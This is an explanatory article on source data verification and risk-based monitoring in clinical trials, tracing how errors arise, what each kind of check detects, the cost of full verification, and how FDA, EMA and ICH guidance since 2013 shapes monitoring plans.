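# Risk-based monitoring and partial source data verification in clinical trials

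## How trial data are recorded and checked

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by giving it to one group of patients, giving another group something else, and comparing their outcomes. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, seldom treats patients itself. Hospitals and clinics, called sites, enrol and treat the patients and send the sponsor data about them. A large trial can have more than a hundred sites, so the sponsor relies on data recorded by other people about patients its own staff have never met. Monitoring means overseeing this work while the trial runs. For a long time, the main method was source data verification (SDV), in which a monitor working for the sponsor visits a site and compares the data it reported with the patients' medical records.

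Many sponsors verified every entry for every patient, which is called full or 100% source data verification (SDV). Since 2013, US and European regulators have encouraged sponsors to verify less and to choose what to check based on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. This approach is called risk-based monitoring. How much a trial loses by checking less depends on what full SDV could catch, which is easiest to see by following a single piece of data from the clinic to the results.

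### One blood-pressure reading

In an imaginary trial of a drug for high blood pressure, the protocol (the trial's written plan) requires a reading at every visit after the patient has sat quietly for five minutes. A nurse takes a reading of 148 over 92 and writes it in the patient's medical notes. That entry is the source record, the first record of a piece of data. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), which sets out the international standard for conducting trials, also applies the term to hospital charts, laboratory and pharmacy records, patients' electronic diaries and the output of wearable sensors.

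Problems can arise before anyone copies the data. If the blood pressure cuff is too small for the patient's arm, the note records a reading that is too high. If the nurse skipped the five minutes' rest, the site has breached the protocol. If the patient never came and someone wrote down a plausible number, the record is fabricated, but the note looks the same in all three cases.

Next, a coordinator at the site opens the case report form (CRF), the trial's own form for each patient, and types in the reading. The coordinator may mistype 148 as 184, or leave something out. For example, the note may also mention that the patient fainted on Tuesday, but nobody enters the faint as an adverse event. In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) compared the data from a British trial of 533 patients before and after source data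 verification (SDV), and found both kinds of error. The original database gave one patient's date of death as 7 September 2003, while the verified one gave 7 September 2004. Another pair of dates differed by a month (21 August and 21 September). For 29 patients, the monitors found a date of death that was missing from the original database, mostly because the patients had died late in the trial, after their last recorded follow-up.

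Some trial data have no second record. The protocol can allow staff to enter certain items directly into the case report form (CRF), which then counts as the source. If a nurse types a value of 148 straight into the CRF on a tablet, a monitor has nothing to compare it with.

Data from the form go into the trial database, where software runs simple checks, such as whether a value is within a plausible range or a visit falls after the patient joined the trial. A blood pressure of 1,480 would fail, but 184 entered in place of 148 would probably pass, because plenty of patients have a pressure of 184. When the software, a data manager or a monitor flags an entry, the sponsor sends the site a query, which is a request to explain or correct it. The coordinator looks at the original note, sees 148 and changes the form. Good Clinical Practice has long required authorised site staff to date such changes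 and, where necessary, explain them, and electronic systems now keep an audit trail of who changed what and when. Queries can also introduce errors. A hurried coordinator may replace a correct but unusual value with a more ordinary one, or someone may alter the note to match the form, so that every later comparison of the two passes.

Finally, a statistician averages the readings. If a blood pressure of 148 was entered as 184 and never corrected, it raises the mean of a group of 200 patients by 0.18 millimetres of mercury, which is too little to matter. A similar slip in a date of death matters more in a trial that measures survival. Errors that repeatedly go in the same direction in one treatment group also matter more, because averaging does not cancel them out.

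### What each check can detect

Source data verification (SDV) compares the entries in the case report form (CRF) with the source records. In source data review (SDR), the monitor reads the same records to judge whether staff followed the protocol and whether the records themselves are sound. Monitors have traditionally done both during visits to each site, known as on-site monitoring, where they can also inspect equipment, look through consent forms and talk to staff. In central monitoring, people away from the sites review the data from all sites together as they accumulate. These checks can miss different kinds of errors in a blood-pressure reading.

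| Fault | SDV | Source data review | Other checks on a visit | Central monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error: 148 becomes 184 | Yes | Not by itself | No | Only if 184 stands out from the patient's other readings |
| Omission: the faint never reaches the form | Depends on how the monitor works | Yes, if the note mentions it | Perhaps, if staff bring it up | Only as a pattern, if the site reports far fewer events than others |
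| Wrong measurement: the cuff is too small | No, note and form agree | Rarely | Yes, if the monitor looks at the cuff | Perhaps, if the whole site's readings run high |
| Breach of protocol: no rest before the reading | No, unless the form asks about it | Yes, if the note gives the times | Yes, if the monitor asks how the nurse takes readings | Not this one, though a visit on the wrong date would show |
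| Invented record: there was no reading | No, if the forger also wrote the note | Perhaps, if nothing else in the file points to a visit | Perhaps, if staff do not remember the patient | Perhaps, if the site's readings vary too little |

Most of the "no" entries in the SDV column are there because SDV shows only that an entry agrees with its source, and the source can be wrong. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a literature review, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) say it is a mistake to conclude that data are correct because they were all verified against the source. If every blood pressure cuff in a trial was too small, for example, all the data could match the source and the blood pressure readings would still be wrong.

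Source data verification (SDV) may or may not catch omissions, because the term is used for two different methods. Some monitors start from the form and check each entry against the patient's notes. They would miss a faint that was recorded in the notes but left off the form, because no entry would lead them to it. Others read the notes from beginning to end and check that everything relevant reached the form, so they would find the faint. Hamidi and colleagues treated these as separate methods when they gathered data from published studies. A claim that monitors "verified 100%" of a trial is hard to interpret without knowing which method they used.

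Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, graded what monitors found on 94 visits to the sites of three cancer trials. Among the findings they graded as major when first reported, 25 were serious or otherwise notable medical events that the site had not reported, and 12 were unreported endpoints, the outcomes that a trial exists to measure. Another 19 were discrepancies between the source and important data, so omissions outnumbered mismatches by about two to one. Most of the major findings, 219 of 298, were faults in patients' consent, such as missing signatures or a failure to ask again when the information for patients changed, which comparing numbers on a form with numbers in a chart would not have found.

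SDV can miss protocol breaches even when the trial's own data show them. Four patients in the cancer trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues studied were ineligible. Three had had their CT scan outside the permitted 30 days before joining, and one had the wrong type of cancer. The trial's original data already identified all four as ineligible, but the monitors who later verified every patient's data against the source missed them. The scan breaches were probably missed because SDV checks whether a date matches the notes, not whether it falls within the permitted period. The European Medicines Agency's edition of the standard now lists source data review and source data verification as separate activities, which makes it harder for a sponsor to assume that verification includes review.

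Central monitoring misses most copying errors that a site visit could catch, because a statistician in the sponsor's office cannot open the medical notes. But she can compare one site with all the others, which a monitor at a single hospital cannot do. Tudur Smith and colleagues describe a European stroke trial in which central methods first exposed fabricated data on 438 patients at a site where visits had raised no concerns.

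Central staff can also check trial data against a source that the site does not control. Tudur Smith and colleagues matched their patients against the national register of deaths and found one death that was in neither the original database nor the verified one. This comes closer than SDV to checking whether the data are true, because errors in the register and in the hospital's records can arise independently. The register is not a gold standard either, since at the time of the analysis it could not be used to confirm the deaths of five patients, four of whom site staff later confirmed had died.

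An audit is an examination of a trial or site, including its monitoring, by people who had no part in running it. An auditor might discover that a monitor had signed off our patient's readings without opening the notes, or that nobody at the site had ever received instructions about cuffs. Sponsors commission audits. When a regulator sends its own officials to examine the records, this is called an inspection, and the prospect of one has considerably influenced how sponsors monitor trials.

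### How full verification became the custom

Hamidi and colleagues date the earliest reported comparison of study data with original records to 1746. The practice of checking all the data this way is much more recent, and no international rule required it.

Sponsors usually had in mind the first version of Good Clinical Practice. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on common standards, endorsed it in 1996. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in 1997 as *International Conference on Harmonisation; Good Clinical Practice*. The guideline made monitors responsible for checking CRF entries against source documents, but its text allowed partial SDV from the start. It set no percentage and left the extent of monitoring to the sponsor, who was to consider the trial's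 purpose, design, complexity, size and endpoints. It added that "statistically controlled sampling may be an acceptable method" of choosing which data to verify. The FDA also attached a notice that the guideline was not binding on the agency or the public.

A nervous reader could still take the guideline to require routine site visits and equal attention to every item. The passage on the extent of monitoring says that site visits are generally needed before, during and after the trial, and it reserves reliance on central monitoring for "exceptional circumstances". The list of the monitor's duties has seventeen items, two of them with subdivisions. It includes accurate reporting of every dose change, missed visit, concomitant medicine and dropout, without indicating that some of these matter more than others. The list begins by limiting the duties to those "relevant and necessary to the trial",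 but that qualification is easy to overlook. Tudur Smith and colleagues consider that the guideline is "frequently misinterpreted" and that trials often include routine visits as a result. In *What is the purpose of clinical trial monitoring?*, Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues (2022) complain that ICH has kept the same definition of monitoring's purpose since 1996 without giving detailed instructions on how to monitor, so sponsors have interpreted the definition for themselves and practice has varied widely.

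Fraud encouraged stricter interpretations of the guidance. Stenning and colleagues attribute the spread of on-site monitoring since the 1990s to the guidance and several prominent cases of fabricated data. The American case involved the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, a publicly funded group that ran cancer trials. Monitoring had varied widely among the multicentre studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and according to Hamidi and colleagues, the NIH tightened its requirements after fraud was discovered in the group. The reaction is understandable, but full SDV is poorly suited to detecting fraud. It can find data falsified only on the trial form, but it misses data falsified consistently on both the form and the patient's chart.

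The other motive for full SDV was fear of inspection. This is harder to document than the fraud cases, and the argument for it rests mostly on incentives. The guideline gave no required proportion, so a sponsor that had verified a fifth of its data might have to explain to an inspector why that was enough. Verifying everything avoided the question. The extra visits were a predictable expense, while a regulator's doubts about a pivotal trial could prevent a new drug from being approved. Hamidi and colleagues describe full SDV as having supplied a "convenient answer" to questions about data quality, which fits this account. It also fits that full SDV was mainly an industry practice, since publicly funded and investigator-led trials had less money and traditionally monitored less.

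### What it costs

Published estimates of the cost of on-site monitoring are common but hard to trace to solid evidence. The most familiar puts it at 25 to 30% of the cost of phase III cardiovascular trials, the large late-stage trials that come before approval. This figure probably comes from *Reducing the costs of phase III cardiovascular clinical trials* (Eisenstein, Lemons and colleagues, 2005), which used two hypothetical trials rather than the accounts of real ones. One had 17,000 patients with acute coronary syndromes and the other had 14,500 with heart failure. Six experts from the pharmaceutical industry estimated the resources each trial would need, and the researchers put those estimates through a cost model. The total for the coronary trial ranged from 57 to 158 million dollars depending on the expert. Because the totals varied so much, monitoring's estimated share of them is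 a rough guide at best.

A 2005 survey of Swedish pharmaceutical companies, cited by Tudur Smith and colleagues, found that source data verification accounted for half the cost of activities related to Good Clinical Practice in phase III trials, or about 90 million dollars for a phase III programme. Its share of the total trial cost is smaller because trials have other expenses. An estimate from 2000 put the cost of a single site visit in a cancer trial at 1,500 dollars, excluding the salaries of staff whom the visit took away from their usual work.

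Hamidi and colleagues collected more recent citations, in which SDV takes up 46% of monitors' time on site and 25 to 40% of a trial's total cost. That cost range is hard to reconcile with the cardiovascular figure. If on-site monitoring costs 25 to 30% of a trial and SDV fills 46% of the monitors' time, SDV should cost roughly 12 to 14% of the trial, about half the bottom of the range. The numbers could all be right, since the trials differ and SDV's share of monitors' time may not match its share of monitoring costs. It seems at least as likely that someone in the chain of citations mistook a figure for monitoring for a figure for SDV. Full SDV is clearly expensive, but estimating what a particular trial would save by cutting it requires that trial's own budget.

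## What regulators have asked for since 2013

Good Clinical Practice has allowed sponsors to verify a sample of their data since 1996, yet most companies kept sending monitors to check every patient's data. In August 2013 the FDA advised them to reconsider this practice. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave similar advice in November, and both agencies have since adopted international guidelines that go further. None of these texts requires sponsors to verify a set percentage of data or forbids full SDV.

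### What the law requires

The binding rules on monitoring are brief. US regulations require the sponsor of a drug trial to ensure "proper monitoring", and the regulations for medical devices use almost the same words. *Oversight of Clinical Investigations*, the FDA's August 2013 guidance, points out that the regulations don't specify a method. A sponsor may transfer the monitoring of a drug trial to a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for others, but must do so in writing and still oversee the work.

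European law similarly requires the sponsor to "adequately monitor" a trial. Under Article 48 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), the sponsor decides how much monitoring is needed after assessing the trial's characteristics. The CCMO, the Dutch committee that oversees medical research on people, lists three of these characteristics in *Supervision*: whether the trial is a "low-intervention" one, what its objective and methods are, and how far the treatment departs from normal practice. A low-intervention trial tests authorised medicines, used much as doctors already use them, at little extra risk to patients. The sponsor of a trial comparing two familiar blood-pressure tablets could therefore justify much lighter monitoring than the sponsor of a new drug's first test in people.

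The other texts are guidance. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended, and a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the law. Verifying only a fifth of the data does not in itself break any US rule, but the law requires a company's monitoring as a whole to be "proper". A company that verified all its data but ignored what its monitors found could fail to meet that requirement.

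The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) recommends its final text on Good Clinical Practice to regulators, who then adopt it, according to the cover page of *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025). ICH cannot impose the guideline itself. The FDA adopts it as non-binding guidance. EU law requires sponsors to take "appropriate account" of the ICH guidelines, so the guideline carries somewhat more weight there.

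### The change of course in 2013

The FDA knew that sponsors already monitored trials in very different ways. Companies running major efficacy trials typically sent monitors to each site every four to eight weeks, while some government agencies and cancer research groups visited only once every two or three years. Regulators and doctors had also relied on the results of ISIS and GISSI, large heart-attack trials with no regular site visits, which made it hard to argue that frequent visits were indispensable.

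The FDA wrote that for a particular study "there may be minimal benefit" in SDV that compares all the source data with the case report form for every patient and visit. Comparing the most critical items for a sample of patients and visits might be enough to indicate how accurate the data were. The FDA gave weight, temperature and other medicines taken as examples of items that a sponsor might not consider critical, because a small error rate in them would not affect the outcome. It added that infrequent errors in such data were unlikely to change its conclusions about whether a product was safe and effective. In the imaginary blood-pressure trial, a monitor might check the blood-pressure readings of one patient in five, at some of their visits, and not check their weight or temperature.

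The FDA still allowed sponsors to check everything, listing "comprehensive (100% data verification)" alongside targeted or random review as options for a monitoring plan. It advised more intensive monitoring for complex designs, very ill or vulnerable patients, inexperienced investigators and drugs with little or no history of use in people. It also suggested that sponsors could start with intensive monitoring and reduce it gradually once a site's procedures were working.

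The FDA wanted central monitoring to take over some of the work done on site visits. Central staff could look for missing entries, outliers and readings that varied too little, then send monitors to the sites with apparent problems. To support this, the agency cited a review of one international trial in which central checks could have identified more than 90% of the problems that monitors found on visits. That figure may overstate what central checks would catch in practice, because the reviewers started from problems that monitors had already found, and it is easier to say that a check could have caught a known error than to find an unknown one.

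The FDA acknowledged "limited empirical data" to support any monitoring method, including site visits. Two studies comparing methods, OPTIMON and ADAMON, were still running in June 2013, so the FDA based its recommendations partly on its experience of reviewing applications and inspecting trials. Full SDV had no better evidence behind it, but sponsors were used to it, and the FDA was asking them to change before the studies had reported their results.

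When sponsors check less data, it becomes more important to act on what they find. The FDA advised sponsors to define in advance which results at a site would trigger a change in its monitoring. If one site enrolled patients much faster than the others, or reported far fewer safety problems, the sponsor should consider a targeted visit. After an important breach, the sponsor should look for the root cause and take steps to prevent another. The FDA also recommended audits of the monitoring itself, and noted that many sponsors sent a supervisor on some visits to see whether the monitor was doing the job properly.

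For sponsors who feared inspection, the most useful part of the guidance may have been its account of what inspectors look for. The FDA had explained risk-based monitoring to its own reviewers and inspectors. In its inspection manual, it told field staff that the regulations prescribed no particular technique, and directed them to check whether the sponsor had followed its own monitoring procedures. By that test, a company that promises to verify 20% of its data and does so is in a better position than one that promises 100% and verifies 80%. Drug sponsors could also ask the FDA about a monitoring plan at a formal meeting before the trial began.

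The EMA's *Reflection paper on risk based quality management in clinical trials* (2013) covered protocol design and data collection as well as monitoring. European inspectors kept finding avoidable problems in trials despite the large sums spent on oversight. The agency concluded that current practices were "not proportionate to risk nor well adapted to achieving the desired goals". Protocols were often too complicated, and sponsors collected data of limited importance and then spent money checking them.

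The EMA was more explicit than the FDA about which checks sponsors could drop. It gave the example of a plan that relied more on central monitoring and audits and verified the variables that mattered to the trial's objectives, with "no or reduced SDV on others". A sponsor could therefore decide never to verify some items. The EMA reasoned that perfection in every aspect of a trial is rarely achievable, or achievable only by spending far more than the benefit justifies.

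The EMA proposed that sponsors set tolerance limits, or ranges of acceptable variation, in advance rather than expect perfection. A blood sample used to measure how quickly a drug leaves the body may have to be taken 60 minutes after the dose, give or take one to three minutes. A routine safety check of blood pressure an hour after the dose might be just as valid 15 minutes early or late. Staff could then ignore small departures and concentrate on the ones that mattered. The EMA thought sponsors could also set limits for copying errors and use them to decide how much SDV a trial needed.

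When a site went outside the limits, the sponsor could respond with extra visits or training. The EMA also suggested triggers based on patterns, such as long delays in reporting serious adverse events, or blood-pressure readings at one site that kept ending in the same digit. SDV probably wouldn't detect the problem with those readings, because a nurse who rounds to the nearest ten usually writes the rounded number in the notes too.

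### How Good Clinical Practice caught up

ICH added these ideas to Good Clinical Practice on 9 November 2016, in the version called E6(R2), which took effect in the EU on 14 June 2017. ICH inserted new passages, each headed "Addendum", into the 1996 guideline and kept most of the old text. As a result, some adjacent passages in the EMA's *Guideline for good clinical practice E6(R2)* fit together awkwardly. For example, a new passage allows sponsors to rely on central monitoring alone "where justified", just below the old one that reserves this for "exceptional circumstances".

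The standard also kept the old list of monitors' duties, including verifying that "the data required by the protocol" were accurate on the case report form and consistent with the source. The protocol requires more or less all the data in a trial, so in 2017 a cautious company could still read this line of the current standard as a demand for full SDV, even though the old allowance for sampling also remained.

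In April 2023, the FDA issued further guidance as questions and answers, *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations* (2023). It advised sponsors to use their risk assessment to decide how much SDV to do and to focus it on critical data and processes. They should then be able to run a good trial "without necessarily having to conduct frequent routine visits" to every site or extensive SDV. In a footnote, the FDA defined SDV as confirming that the data in the efficacy and safety analyses reflect the source, which excludes data not used in those analyses.

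The new advice on sampling was more demanding. It said that a monitoring plan should identify the records monitors will check and explain why they give "a representative picture of the overall information". Checking only the first few patients at each site, though convenient, may not give that picture, because data quality can decline as a trial goes on. In the trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues studied, the unrecorded deaths came late, so a sample of early patients or visits would probably have missed most of them. Checking only the critical items raises a similar problem, because monitors learn nothing about errors in the rest.

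The FDA also said that sponsors should monitor not only for the important risks they expect, but also for unlikely events that would do serious harm and problems that nobody foresaw. When monitors found an important fault at one site, the FDA wanted the sponsor to check whether other sites had it too and whether the protocol had caused it. If ten sites misread the same instruction, correcting the entries at only one would leave the fault at the other nine. Possible remedies included retraining staff, rewriting the protocol and stopping enrolment at a site until it had resolved the problem.

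ICH adopted E6(R3) on 6 January 2025, replacing the 1996 text. The table compares the three versions on the points that matter most for partial SDV.

| Subject | 1996 text | 2016 addendum | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data to verify | The data required by the protocol; sampling may be acceptable | Old wording kept, but the plan should emphasise critical data | The required data that the monitoring plan marks as more critical |
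| Size of the sample | No percentage | No percentage | No percentage, but the sponsor may need to adjust it if checks suggest poor data |
| Central monitoring without site visits | Only in exceptional circumstances | Where the sponsor can justify it | An accepted option |
| Response to a serious breach | Prompt action to secure compliance | Find the root cause, correct it and prevent a recurrence | As in 2016, and confirm that the remedy is adequate |
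| Site with serious breaches that persist | End its part in the trial | No change | Consider ending its part in the trial |

The most important change is in the first row. Monitors should now verify data that are both required by the protocol and "identified as data of higher criticality in the monitoring plan". The sentence that seemed to support full SDV now supports targeted SDV. Monitors still have a broader duty to check that the reported data are accurate and complete, but they can do this "on the basis of using samples", with help from data analysis.

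In its edition of the guideline, the European Medicines Agency also asks sponsors to explain their choice of monitoring methods, base the amount of monitoring on identified risks and consider the burden on sites. These requests apply to every plan, including one for full SDV. A sponsor can still verify every temperature reading in a trial of 10,000 people, but its plan should explain why. The guideline allows other approaches if the sponsor can justify them and they serve the same purpose.

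E6(R3) took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. The FDA announced its own edition in the Federal Register (2025) on 9 September and emphasised proportionality in the notice. Both editions included the principles and Annex 1, which contains the passages on monitoring and SDV.

Annex 2, which came later, covers newer kinds of trial, including those that collect data remotely, draw on records from routine care or have patients' usual doctors and nurses carry out some of the trial's activities. It was still a draft when the FDA published its notice. ICH's regulators endorsed the final version on 3 June 2026, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published an edition combining it with the rest of the guideline on 14 July. The EMA gives 15 January 2027 as the date Annex 2 takes effect in the EU. Sponsors there can reduce SDV before then, since Annex 1 already applies.

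### Checking source records remotely

In remote SDV, the monitor compares the same two records as on a visit, but from elsewhere, by logging in to the hospital's record system or reading copies the site has sent. Unlike central monitoring, it requires access to the patients' notes. Remote SDV can also be full SDV, in which case the monitor avoids the journey but still has to read every record.

In 2013 the FDA recommended that sponsors verify critical data remotely where they could get access to the source. Sites could also send signed consent forms by fax or email, or upload them to a secure website. The FDA recognised that hospitals might refuse access to their electronic records because of privacy, security or technical problems. A hospital's system may hold the records of thousands of people who never joined the trial, and a monitor employed by a drug company should not see them. Under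 E6(R2), sponsors had to verify that each patient had agreed in writing to direct access to their medical records.

In 2020, many hospitals stopped admitting monitors because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and regulators issued temporary guidance for trials already under way. The FDA advised sponsors who could not visit sites to make more use of central and remote monitoring. European regulators were stricter about remote SDV. At first they accepted it only in trials of treatments or vaccines for COVID-19, and for the final data checks in pivotal trials of serious diseases that had no satisfactory treatment. They saw it as an emergency measure, justified by the harm that unverified data might do in those trials.

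E6(R3) has no such restriction. Under Annex 1, site monitoring may take place in person or remotely, and it may include "remote and secure, direct read-only access" to source records. Monitors must still comply with data protection law and the hospital's own policies, so a hospital may still refuse remote access.

Remote access is also a weaker substitute for a site visit than for SDV. A monitor working from home can compare the note with the form, but cannot inspect the blood pressure cuff or watch the nurse take a reading. If the hospital keeps paper notes, site staff have to copy them and perhaps black out names, which moves some of the work from the sponsor to the site. Staff also choose which pages to send, and a monitor who receives only the pages that match the form has little chance of finding a fainting episode that nobody entered.

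### Why sponsors kept full SDV

Regulators can permit partial SDV, but each sponsor still has to decide to use it. In 2013 the FDA expected sponsors to keep some site visits for the foreseeable future but make fewer of them as methods improved. Ten years later it concluded that sponsors might benefit from further advice on how to plan risk-based monitoring and act on the results. This suggests that many sponsors still found it difficult, although it does not show how many trials had changed their monitoring.

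In 2013, the FDA reported that companies made frequent site visits and verified all data at least partly because they mistakenly believed the agency preferred it. The EMA found a similar problem in Europe, where sponsors could misunderstand or "over-interpret" the rules and overlook the flexibility they already had. If misunderstanding were the only cause, the 2013 guidance should have greatly reduced the practice.

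The EMA also blamed aversion to risk, which is harder to change through guidance. Its paper described institutions that tried to reduce risks without much sense of how large they were, and companies that applied a single model of monitoring to every trial. These habits were "deeply embedded in the culture and thinking" of the organisations. They can last because a manager who cuts SDV saves the company money but may have to answer personally for an error that a monitor would have caught. Keeping full SDV lets the manager say that every entry was checked, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

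Some of the guidance may have strengthened this incentive to use full SDV. In 2023 the FDA warned that if a sponsor used risk-based monitoring, inspectors might ask for its initial risk assessment and any updates. The sponsor would also need to explain its sampling, which a sponsor using full SDV would not have to do. E6(R3) should reduce that advantage because every monitoring plan now needs a rationale. But this depends on inspectors questioning excessive checking as readily as they question too little, and the guideline does not ensure that they will.

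The British government's guidance, *Oversight and monitoring activities*, calls the traditional approach to monitoring "extremely resource intensive" and recommends that sponsors concentrate on activities and data where errors would harm patients or distort the results. A cautious sponsor can still fully check the data where it most fears an error. For example, it might verify consent, eligibility and the main outcome for every patient, and a random 20% of everything else. That plan is compatible with all the regulators' texts, as long as the sponsor can explain it. Calling it "100% SDV of critical data" is accurate, but readers who notice only the percentage will think that the sponsor checked all the trial's data.

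## How a monitoring plan decides what to check

A sponsor that verifies consent, eligibility and the main outcome for every patient, plus a random 20% of everything else, needs a reason for choosing those items and that percentage, but sponsors have often lacked one. *The German approach* (Brosteanu, 2006) describes a survey of German trials without commercial sponsors, in which the amount of on-site monitoring depended on the budget and the research group's habits, and hardly at all on the trial itself. Some grant applications included no money for quality assurance, while others included "exorbitant sums".

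In risk-based monitoring, the sponsor lists the data and activities that matter most, works out what could go wrong with each, changes the trial's design to remove as many of those risks as it can, and assigns checks to the rest. The FDA set out these steps in 2013. In 2023 it stressed that sponsors should start while still designing the protocol, when a risky procedure is easiest to change.

### Choosing the critical data

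ICH E6(R3), the current Good Clinical Practice standard, tells sponsors to identify the factors critical to a trial's quality, those whose failure would endanger patients or make the results unreliable. According to the news report *EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*, this idea comes from ICH E8(R1), a companion guideline on clinical studies in general. The Danish Medicines Agency (2025) warns sponsors not to read E6(R3) in isolation, because it applies E8(R1)'s guidance on trial design to the conduct of trials.

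The FDA's 2013 guidance lists what a sponsor should ordinarily treat as critical. The list starts with consent and with the eligibility rules that exclude people the drug might harm. It also includes giving patients the right treatment, accounting for the treatment supply, measuring the endpoints, and carrying out the safety assessments in the protocol. Serious adverse events and deaths are critical, as are withdrawals, since a patient may leave a trial because of a side effect. The list also includes blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment.

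The list can be short. *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*, the protocol of the German surgical trial HASTA, specifies five kinds of core data to verify at half of its sites: consent, eligibility, the treatment performed, the endpoints and serious adverse events.

The FDA warns that even a small number of errors in the endpoints can "profoundly affect" the findings, whereas errors in items such as weight and temperature usually matter less. But an item's importance depends on the trial. A patient's weight may matter little in a blood-pressure trial, but it could be the main outcome in an obesity trial, and in a trial that sets the dose by weight, an error could lead to a toxic dose. A company that reuses its list of critical data from the previous trial has not identified what is critical in the new one, and the rest of the monitoring plan depends on that step.

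### Rating the risks

For each critical item or activity, the FDA advises sponsors to consider how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone would detect it. Sponsors choose how to rate these factors. Suppose the sponsor of the imaginary blood-pressure trial scores each factor from 1 to 3, with a 3 for detection meaning that the error is hard to detect, and multiplies the three scores.

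| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Difficulty of detection | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses skip the five minutes' rest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Supply a device that waits five minutes before it measures |
| A faint in the notes never reaches the form | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Read the notes of a sample of patients from beginning to end |
| A coordinator mistypes a blood-pressure reading | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Verify the readings for every patient |
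| A patient joins without giving consent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Check every patient's consent form |
| A coordinator mistypes a weight | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Verify weights in a sample of patients |

The scores are useful mainly as a starting point for discussion, because multiplication lets a low likelihood offset a grave consequence. Treating someone who never agreed to take part is far worse than mistyping a reading, but it scores lower because it is rare. A sponsor that checked only the highest-scoring items could therefore stop checking consent forms. The FDA's later advice to monitor unlikely but serious risks guards against this.

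How easily errors can be detected also affects where the checking should happen. The FDA considers objective endpoints, such as death, hospital admission and laboratory values, better suited to remote verification. If an endpoint requires judgement, such as deciding whether a patient's chest pain counted as a heart attack, a monitor may need to visit the site, read the whole record and discuss with the investigator how they applied the protocol's definition.

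Good ratings depend on the knowledge of the people who make them. The FDA suggests involving investigators, research nurses, data managers and statisticians, and adds that patients' views would be valuable. A nurse, for example, is more likely than a statistician to know that staff in a busy clinic don't have five minutes to spare.

### Removing risks before checking for them

The device in the table's first row prevents the fault, so monitors no longer have to look for it. This approach is called quality by design. The FDA puts it ahead of monitoring and warns that an ambiguous or badly designed protocol can make a trial unreliable "despite rigorous monitoring".

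Kelly, Hounsome and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring trial conduct is consistent with trial design*, note that some protocols do not say whether staff should keep collecting data from patients who stop taking the treatment. Staff who have worked on early drug trials, where data collection often ends at that point, may assume in good faith that the same rule applies. The trial then loses the outcomes of patients who did badly on the drug. Source data verification would not reveal the mistake, because the missing data are in neither the form nor the trial's records.

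The form itself can also contain errors. Research teams often retype established questionnaires from paper or adapt them for an earlier study, and Kelly and colleagues warn that retyping introduces mistakes. If the word "not" is missing from a question, every answer could match its source and still mean the opposite of what the statistician thinks. Kelly and colleagues recommend getting questionnaires from their original authors or distributors, and setting aside a few hours early in the study to go through the protocol section by section with the whole team.

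Complicated rules cause errors. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports audits of 11 academic trials that found 89 breaches of complicated rules about which other medicines patients could take, mainly in one trial. The paper also reports protocols so specific that they clashed with local clinical practice for no good reason. More SDV would have found more of these breaches, but a simpler rule could have prevented many. Brosteanu and colleagues conclude that "no monitoring strategy can remedy defects in quality of design".

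Some safeguards work before an error can do harm. Under Brosteanu's 2006 proposal, sites would send the trial office evidence of a patient's eligibility before the patient joined. A monitor who finds an ineligible patient six months later can report the breach but cannot undo the treatment. Another suggestion was a three-layer consent form. The trial office's copy would show that the patient had signed, but the name and signature would be illegible. The office could then check every patient's consent without visiting the site or learning who the patient was.

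### Sites, patients, visits and items

Once the sponsor has decided which risks need checks, it must decide where monitors will look. A plan can select sites, patients, visits or data items, and it usually combines them. Monitors could take "We verify 20% of the secondary outcomes" to mean checking every secondary outcome for a fifth of the patients, or a fifth of those outcomes for every patient.

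Whether monitors sample whole sites or some patients at every site affects which errors they find, even when the number of entries checked stays the same. In a trial with 30 sites and 20 patients at each, a monitor could check 120 patients by covering everyone at six randomly chosen sites or four randomly chosen patients at every site. If one site has misunderstood an instruction and half its patients' records are wrong, the first plan has a 20% chance of including that site. The second plan always includes it and has a 95.7% chance of selecting at least one affected patient. Sampling whole sites saves travel, though, and Brosteanu's 2006 proposal allowed this approach for trials with very low risk, where monitors would visit only 10 to 20% of sites.

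Selecting patients rather than scattered entries also lets the monitor read each patient's notes from beginning to end. Some entries need this wider reading even if they look simple. When a form states that a patient has had no hospital admissions since the last visit, the notes may contain no single line to compare it with. The monitor must then look through the medical record for an admission that would contradict the form, a check the FDA calls corroboration.

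Within any of these units, the sponsor can choose what to check deliberately or at random. Targeted selection focuses on places where the sponsor expects problems or where an error would do the most damage. Random selection gives a better estimate of how many errors remain in the unchecked data, because every patient has a known chance of selection. Checking only the worst sites would overestimate the trial's error rate, and checking only the most experienced sites would probably underestimate it. Random selection can also reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for.

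The monitoring plan in *Effect of Roxadustat on Cardiometabolism in Healthy Individuals (ROXACardioMeta)* (Klemola, Tapio and colleagues, 2026) combines checks of selected items for every participant with full SDV for a sample. The Finnish trial gives an anaemia drug to 24 healthy volunteers, and its principal investigator rated the trial as medium risk on a three-level scale. The monitor checks consent, eligibility, serious adverse events and the primary endpoint for every volunteer. The monitor also performs full SDV for the first two volunteers and every third one after that, a total of nine or ten depending on where the count starts.

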